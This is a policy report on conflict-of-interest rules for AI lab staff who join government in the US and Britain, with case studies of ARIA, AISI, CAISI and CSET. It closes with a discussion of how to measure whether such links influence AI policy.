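Suppose an engineer takes two years' leave from an AI lab to join a federal agency. The engineer has unvested shares worth $1 million, which will keep vesting on their original schedule, and the lab has agreed to take the engineer back. Section 209 should allow this, but granting the engineer extra shares for joining the government could violate the rule.

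The agency first asks the engineer to fix its payroll software. The task is unlikely to change the lab's value, so the engineer can do it. If the agency later decides to buy an AI tool for the payroll office and the lab bids for the contract, the engineer has to stay out of that decision. A colleague can make it, and the engineer can continue with the rest of the project.

The agency then asks for help with a safety-testing standard that the lab must meet before releasing a model. A strict standard could delay the lab's next product, so it would have a direct and predictable effect on the shares. Section 208 would apply regardless of the size of that effect, even if the standard changed the shares' value by only 0.1 percent, or $1,000.

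None of the ways around the restriction works well here:

- **Exemption:** the shares are worth 40 times the $25,000 limit for a single company, and the limit applies only to publicly traded shares.
- **Waiver:** an official would have to write that $1 million is unlikely to affect the engineer's judgement, when it is about five years' pay at the top of the Tech Force scale.
- **Sale:** the engineer cannot sell shares that have not vested and could only give them up. The promise of a job at the lab would still create a conflict.
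- **Recusal:** the engineer could not draft the standard, recommend changes or advise the people writing it, which leaves nothing of the assignment.

The engineer could take part by resigning from the lab, giving up the shares and the promised job, and not negotiating for a new one. The table compares the engineer's position before and after these steps, assuming the agency grants no waiver.

| Task | On leave, with shares and a promised job | After resigning, with neither |
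|---|---|---|
| Fix payroll software | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choose a supplier when the lab is bidding | Barred | Usually barred for a year, unless the agency authorises it |
| Write a testing standard for a few labs | Barred | Allowed |
| Test the lab's own model | Barred | Usually barred for a year, unless the agency authorises it |
| Test a close rival's model | Probably barred | Allowed |

The last row is uncertain because two official examples reach different conclusions. An employee who owns shares in a computer company may judge a rival's bid for a library search system if that company is not bidding, because any effect on the shares would be indirect and speculative. But an adviser with $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar lung cancer drug needs an exemption to review a competitor's drug. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a test that could delay a rival's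 model is probably closer to the drug review.

### What this means for the Tech Force

When OPM launched the Tech Force, its director, Scott Kupor, said company staff would have to follow ethics regulations but would not have to sell their shares. *You can make up to $200K working in Trump's new 'Tech Force'* (Smith, 2025) also quotes Rob Shriver, a former acting OPM director, who asked what rules would guard against conflicts of interest.

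Recusal is a reasonable way to handle conflicts of interest in much of the software work that OPM advertises. It may be harder for managers from Microsoft or Google, because those companies sell so much to the government. A manager who recommends replacing an old computer system may also be deciding whether an agency buys more from their employer.

A manager who keeps shares in their lab could not work on the rules that bind it, which largely defeats the purpose of bringing in someone from a lab to work on AI policy. OPM could tell applicants this before they leave their labs, so that nobody takes two years' leave expecting to work on AI regulation and is then assigned to unrelated work, such as repairing payroll software.

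### After leaving the US government

American law lets former officials work for any employer, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, but section 207 limits what they can do for that employer. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) describes the limits for most of its staff. Former staff may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific contract, case or investigation in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years if the matter was only under their responsibility during their last year in government.

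Senior staff must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency on behalf of anyone else. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) defines them as civilians whose base pay is at least $197,220. The AI research scientist post that NIST advertised in 2026 paid at most $197,200, $20 below that threshold. Someone in that post could help write a general testing standard, leave for a lab and immediately lobby NIST to weaken it. They could not lobby NIST over a specific testing agreement with the lab if they had worked on it.

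NIST also counts as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. A former CAISI director who was not a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee could therefore lobby another part of the department, such as the bureau that controls exports, without waiting a year.

These restrictions mostly apply to contact with government, so a former tester can advise a lab's lobbyists behind the scenes. As long as the advice does not draw on protected information, the tester could explain which arguments CAISI's staff find persuasive, and the lobbyists could then make those arguments themselves.

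Violating section 207 can bring up to five years in prison. It is hard to judge how well the government enforces its conflict-of-interest rules. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from TRAC, a service that tracks federal prosecutions, lists only two prosecutions under section 208 in part of the 2026 fiscal year. The low number may mean that officials usually obey the law, or that prosecutors seldom learn of violations.

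### British rules on outside jobs

Britain's Business Appointment Rules, which cover former ministers and officials, can ban lobbying. In principle, they can also make someone wait before taking a job, which American law does not do.

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases. It could not punish people who ignored it, and critics had long called it toothless. The government then abolished the committee and split its work between the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who advises former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which deals with the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Departments still decide cases involving more junior staff, probably including most of AISI's engineers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now face a demand to repay their severance money.

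These rules apply mainly to people who leave public office, but in September 2026 the government had to deal with someone who joined an AI lab while keeping a public post.

### Matt Clifford, Anthropic and ARIA

Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and was the Prime Minister's AI adviser until 2025. He also helped to set up the taskforce that became AISI. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, from its founding.

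At the start of September 2026, Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would answer to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who had co-led California's expert group on AI. Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, which bought AI services from several companies, including Anthropic. The agency's chair would therefore be working for one of its suppliers.

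Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from conflicting matters and that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ARIA's executive staff, not its chair, decided what to buy and how much to spend on each programme. Anthropic also said that an "ethical wall" kept Clifford from seeing ARIA's commercial discussions with the company, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

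An ARIA spokesperson similarly said that the ministry had formally reviewed the two roles and agreed "robust mitigations", including Clifford's withdrawal from any ARIA business that might create a conflict.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that holding both posts created a "clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop commercially valuable information from leaking to Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

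Clifford announced his resignation as chair the following Monday, five days after joining Anthropic. He said he had finished a full term and did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. He agreed to the Secretary of State's request to stay for another two months, until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor.

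Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government could weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

The agreed safeguards dealt well with ARIA's purchases from Anthropic, because Clifford could leave those entirely to other people. They were less suited to the rest of his job as chair. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so Clifford could learn which ideas the agency expected to succeed from a discussion of its priorities, even if no contract with Anthropic was being discussed. His job at Anthropic was also to deal with governments, including the one that had appointed him. Even if he recused himself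 from ARIA's decisions, a minister could discuss ARIA with him one day and meet him as Anthropic's representative the next.

American regulations are clearer on Onwurah's last question. An agency can make an employee give up an outside role if recusal would seriously interfere with the job. In one official example, the federal land agency can require an employee to resign as the unpaid vice-president of a wild horse charity before promotion to a policy post, because the charity regularly comments on the agency's grazing rules. Clifford's outside role was paid, and the company had more at stake than the charity did.

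### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, also had financial ties to AI companies when he became the first chair of the taskforce that turned into AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists what he agreed to do about them.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his shares in Faculty, though the department had not required it. The sale prices were based on the shares' value in June 2023, when he took the post, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

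Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but the agreement required him to stay out of its investment decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with outside businesses.

Hogarth's terms were stronger than Clifford's in two ways. Hogarth gave up his financial interest in the labs he would oversee, whereas Clifford was about to earn a salary from one. The department also published Hogarth's terms, so anyone could see which companies were involved and object if something was missing, but MPs had to ask for the assessment of Clifford's roles after he had taken the job.

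A published declaration does not always let outsiders check for conflicts of interest. In August 2026, Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies, published the *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which covers its new managing partner. According to the declaration, Ashman will stay out of decisions that might conflict with her interests, on terms agreed with the department's top civil servant. The declaration does not name those interests, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions she should avoid.

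### The price of strict and loose rules

Strict rules can exclude the people with the most current knowledge. To work on the testing standard, the engineer in the example would have to give up $1 million and accept lower pay. Many would refuse, and those who accepted might be already rich or hold shares that had lost most of their value. Hogarth accepted demanding terms and still served, but he was an established investor with other business interests, so he had much less to lose than an engineer with most of their savings in one lab.

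Loose rules can also deprive a government of the expertise it wanted. ARIA lost an experienced chair, Clifford, after MPs found its safeguards unconvincing, and its independence was in question when the search for a replacement began. Agreeing stricter terms beforehand, or making Clifford choose between the two posts, would have avoided the public dispute.

A lab could make strict rules more affordable for a departing engineer by buying out their unvested shares at a fixed price, based on current value. The engineer would then have no stake in the lab's success. Under US rules, such a special payment could bar the engineer from matters to which the lab is a party for two years instead of one, but an engineer who had fully resigned could still work on a general testing standard. However, the lab would decide who received the payment, and might offer it only to engineers whose views it liked.

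If the government needs advice for only a few days, the engineer could join a federal advisory committee. An agency can grant a committee member a waiver if its need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest, which is an easier test than the one for full-time staff. More simply, the agency could publish the draft standard and invite the engineer to comment while still working at the lab. Officials would get the technical advice, and everyone could see which company employed the engineer.

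## Whether these links have changed AI policy

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the assumption that links with AI labs can change policy, and the people who pay for fellowships and briefings assume the same. Few people have checked whether these links do change policy.

### How few schemes have an evaluation

The best count of such schemes covers research in general, not AI specifically. *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for every British organisation that brings research into policy, and a sample from other countries. It found 513 organisations running 1,923 initiatives, from newsletters to secondments, but only 57 organisations had published evaluations.

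Oliver and colleagues report that 6 percent of initiatives had been evaluated (141 of 2,321). The 2,321 is the sum of the rows in a table of nine kinds of activity, such as communicating research, training researchers and forming partnerships. There were only 1,923 initiatives, but an initiative that both trains researchers and introduces them to officials appears in two rows. The 141 is a sum of the same rows, so it may also count some initiatives twice. The paper also gives a range of 3 to 13 percent, and *What works to promote academic-policy engagement?* (2022), a summary of the project on the Government Science and Engineering blog, uses 3 percent.

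Schemes that build researchers' policy skills, often through secondments and internships, were evaluated less often than average, with evaluations for only 9 of 253. Those evaluations mostly found that the visitors benefited and that their hosts gained an extra worker during the visit.

Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation showing that a scheme had led decision-makers to use more evidence. Their search ended in December 2020, before the trial in Congress and the experiment with Brazilian mayors appeared. Those two studies fill part of the gap, but neither concerns AI. According to *Leading research–policy engagement* (Martin, 2025), the field was still short of evidence, and most studies were organisations' own accounts of a single case.

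A scheme that has not been evaluated may still work, but schemes compete for officials' time. Oliver and colleagues warn that an official who has had a disappointing meeting may be less willing to agree to the next one, so an ineffective AI briefing could make it harder to arrange a better one.

### How to show an effect

The most convincing evidence comes from a comparison group. If offices with an AI fellow write better testing rules than offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one, the fellow is a likely reason. Choosing the offices by lot, as in the trial in Congress, would make it less likely that the offices with fellows already cared more about AI.

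Many important AI policy decisions happen only once, so they have no comparison group. An investigator can still try to trace a policy's wording back to a particular contact. Suppose a draft bill from March requires labs to test each model once, before release. In April an engineer emails the legislator's aide that new software tools can make a released model more dangerous, and suggests a second test whenever a lab adds such tools. The May draft includes the second test in almost the same words. This suggests that the email influenced the bill, because it came before the change and the detail is too unusual to be a likely coincidence.

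The investigator would still have to rule out other explanations. An academic might have sent the aide the same idea in February, or the legislator might already have wanted the second test and asked the engineer only for the wording. An accident in April could have led any office to write a similar clause. Earlier emails would help test the first two explanations. The investigator could test the third by checking whether offices that had never spoken to the engineer made the same change.

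Officials sometimes credit people whose advice they didn't take. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by the researcher Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the rule's binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly so they can defend their rules in court.

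A match between a policy and what an outside organisation wanted is also not enough to show that the organisation influenced it, since the government may have wanted the same thing, as it may have with Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

### Georgetown's CSET and the Biden White House

Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who led a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the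 university every month.

Critics are mainly concerned about who funded CSET. Almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. By 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

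Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows hired under the Act might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, including Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using such people to reduce competition.

Buchanan, whose job was to help write AI policy, probably influenced the chip policy. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the policy's "key architects". It is much less clear that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced the policy through Buchanan. The records the Examiner describes concern hiring and pay, and include no draft of the chip rules or message from a funder.

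The dates also weaken the critics' case. Open Philanthropy was funding CSET by 2019, two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so it can't have started that funding to protect an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's letter asking the government to keep the chip controls dates from 2025, when the controls already existed, so it is weak evidence that the company helped create them.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. Because the government reimbursed Georgetown, taxpayers paid for his work in the White House, whereas Horizon's donors pay for its fellows' work in Congress. But Buchanan was on leave from a university whose research centre depended on Open Philanthropy, so he had an indirect interest in the funder's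 goodwill.

Rivalry with China could explain the chip policy even if donors had no influence. The first Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to American chip technology, and a president who wanted to go further could have found other advisers who agreed. The Examiner also points out that donors often support people who already share their views. Donors can still affect policy by choosing whom to fund, as with Horizon.

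According to the Examiner, the Trump administration eventually rescinded the chip rule despite Anthropic's letter. That could have happened whether the policy depended on the president's priorities or on having Buchanan in the White House. Buchanan's writing about chips from before 2021 would be better evidence. If he already favoured controls, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic cannot explain why he held that view.

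Matheny and Buchanan came to the White House from a university, not a lab. Government testing of AI models offers more direct evidence of whether former lab staff influence policy.

### How AISI got access to the labs' models

The start of government testing before a model's release counts as a governance outcome because it changed testing practice. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected.

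Progress reports listed by the AI Security Institute (AISI) give a rough order of events. By 30 October 2023, the taskforce that became AISI had recruited from OpenAI. Three days later, it reported that governments and leading companies at the Bletchley Park summit had agreed on the importance of testing. By 5 February 2024, AISI had also recruited from DeepMind and had begun testing models before their release.

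The project therefore began with a meeting between a prime minister and company heads, before the government had hired any lab staff for it. But it hired some of them before the testing, so they may have helped turn a general promise into real access. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, says that recruiting from DeepMind and other labs helped AISI build trust with companies. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that AISI had succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent, but he did not say how much each one mattered.

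The AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it unreleased tools and details of their safeguards. Former lab staff could help it get this kind of access, because they know what to ask for and a company may be more willing to share it with people who know how to use it.

The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. A company might welcome such help regardless of where the testers had worked before.

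In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, although Canada, France, Japan and Singapore also have AI institutes. Bradley says AISI's partnership with the US government rests on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network, but Canada is also a member. AISI also has £360 million in government funding and an unusually large number of former lab staff. Any of these advantages could have influenced Anthropic, and one decision about one model is not enough evidence to tell which did.

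CAISI gained similar access with much less money. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, yet by May every major American lab had agreed to let it test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. It had completed more than 40 assessments, and labs sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards to help it look for security risks. American labs have obvious reasons to cooperate with their own government. A former OpenAI researcher also led CAISI's AI safety work in its first year, so comparing it with AISI cannot show how either would have done without former lab staff.

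The institutes could investigate whether personal ties led labs to give them deeper access, because they know when they hired people from each lab and when that lab expanded their access. If OpenAI shared more soon after AISI hired from OpenAI, while other labs did not, personal ties would be a likely reason. AISI could publish those dates without revealing any test results.

Even with better access, AISI cannot make a lab delay or change a model, and the labs do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

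### CAISI's loss of public reporting

CAISI's good relations with the labs did not protect its right to publish. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge (letter from Senator Budd's office, 2026). The NSA's director decides when to share results with AI developers and researchers.

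A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report. Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. He praised its work with the labs and its reports on weaknesses in Chinese models.

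Neither OpenAI's support nor Budd's changed the decision, and CAISI was still not publishing in November. The administration also finalised the rules for its new testing process in August but did not release them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

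The White House meanwhile took more control of CAISI's staff. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

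No law establishes CAISI, and it lacks proper funding, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. So officials could change its role without asking Congress. The White House had reportedly already forced out one director, Collin Burns, over his past job at Anthropic, so ties to a lab could even count against an official.

This episode suggests that links with labs cannot replace political support, but they may still have helped CAISI get models to test. Gizmodo expected it to continue testing internally, so labs may have kept providing models after the public reports stopped. Officials also had a security reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model can carry out a cyberattack might help an attacker. That would justify leaving out dangerous details, but it is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether.

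OpenAI's support for CAISI might also worry critics, because a company may prefer a tester it knows to one run by an intelligence agency. Without published results, outsiders can't judge whether CAISI was too easy on the labs or whether its replacement is stricter.

### What experts say about capture

Interviews can reveal contacts that leave no public record. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies might capture US AI policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and others. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

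Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the more familiar accusation that big AI companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether a particular policy served the public.

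Interviewees identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned companies' influence over academia in ten, companies' control of information in nine, and the status of executives and technical experts in seven. These counts show which channels worried the interviewees, but they don't measure how often each channel changed a policy.

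One former congressional staffer said that having more technical experts sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be a benefit if the experts spot unworkable rules, or a problem if their idea of what is workable comes from the companies. The staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Having an engineer on an official's staff could reduce it.

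No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, the kind of cultural capture another researcher had described in finance. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, so regulators had little opportunity to grow close to the companies.

The interviews also include a case in which a personal link may have given Microsoft extra access. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. It may have had two seats for other reasons, and nobody has shown that the second one affected the Senate roadmap that followed.

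More recently, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented in 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the ways companies can capture policy into 27 types and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate and breaking or reinterpreting existing laws. They call capture an emergency but say they did not try to measure its extent. News reports would also miss most private conversations between engineers and officials.

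Birhane and colleagues cite a claim that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice weakened it at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. Successive drafts show when a text changed, but attributing the change to companies would also require knowing who asked for it and what other reasons the drafters had.

### Evidence sent in public comments

An engineer can also send evidence to the US government without knowing anyone there. Federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalising it. They also ask for comments on broader questions. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten agencies.

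Tran and colleagues compared how much evidence different groups cited in their comments. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. We would expect the opposite if companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, so they found little sign that public comments alone lead to information capture.

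However, companies may not need to put their best evidence in a public comment, because a company with good lobbyists or a former employee inside the agency can explain its case in person. Trade associations may also supply some of this evidence for their members, since they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. The business category covers every kind of company, so it does not show how AI labs in particular behave.

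The study measured what people sent but did not track what agencies did with it. In research on other federal rules, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, but later ones found that businesses and other well-resourced groups had more effect on final rules. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. An engineer without connections could supply both, as far as their contract allowed.

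Comments also make influence easier to trace, because anyone can compare a dated comment with the proposed and final rules. A conversation at a conference leaves no such record, but agencies could create one by asking engineers who advise them privately to submit their main points in writing.

### A fellowship lottery

A fellowship programme could measure part of its effect by choosing among qualified applicants at random. Suppose 120 applicants qualify for 40 places. The programme picks 40 by lot and checks two years later what share of each group works on AI policy in government. If 30 percent of the 80 who were not picked do, the programme can compare the fellows' share with that 30 percent.

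The two groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the programme needs to know how large an effect it could reliably detect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent risk, and 0.84, for the 80 percent power.

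The calculation has three steps:

1. With a 30 percent baseline, the variance for each person is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.
2. With groups of 40 and 80, the standard error is √(0.21 × (1/40 + 1/80)) = 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points.
3. The smallest difference the lottery can reliably detect is 2.8 × 8.9, or about 25 percentage points.

The fellowship would have to raise the share from 30 to 55 percent, or from 12 to 22 of the 40 fellows. This 25-point increase assumes the baseline variance for both groups. Allowing for the slightly larger variance at 55 percent raises the required increase to about 26 points.

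A fellowship could be well worth its cost even if its effect were much smaller. If it raised the share by 10 percentage points, a single lottery would detect this about one time in five. A result that was not statistically significant would therefore be weak evidence about whether the fellowship worked.

Combining several cohorts would help. The smallest detectable difference falls with the square root of the number of cohorts, so four cohorts cut it in half:

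| Cohorts combined | Fellows | Applicants not chosen | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 25 points |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 18 points |
| 4 | 160 | 320 | 12 points |
| 7 | 280 | 560 | 9 points |

TechCongress placed 15 people in 2026, so it would need almost three years to fill one cohort of 40. Several programmes together could reach that number sooner by running lotteries at the same time and asking the same questions afterwards. They should compare fellows only with applicants to the same programme in the same year, because the job market for AI specialists changes quickly.

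Some applicants who lose one lottery will join another fellowship. That would make the first programme look less effective than it is, so the researchers should record which applicants do this. They should also count everyone who wins a place, including those who turn it down, as Hjort and colleagues did with the Brazilian mayors.

Programmes that do not want to choose participants entirely by lottery could still reject anyone they considered unsuitable and offer some places directly to outstanding applicants, as long as they left both groups out of the comparison. Direct offers would leave fewer places for the lottery, so a clear answer would take longer.

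The same follow-up could also test whether fellows learn how policymaking works and build relationships that outlast their posting, as the Government Science and Engineering blog suggests. Researchers could survey both groups on which officials they had spoken to in the past six months and give them a short test on the legislative process.

To show whether fellows had changed a policy, the programme would also need to choose host offices at random and compare their AI bills with those of the offices not chosen. An AI broker could do the same with the offices it helps.
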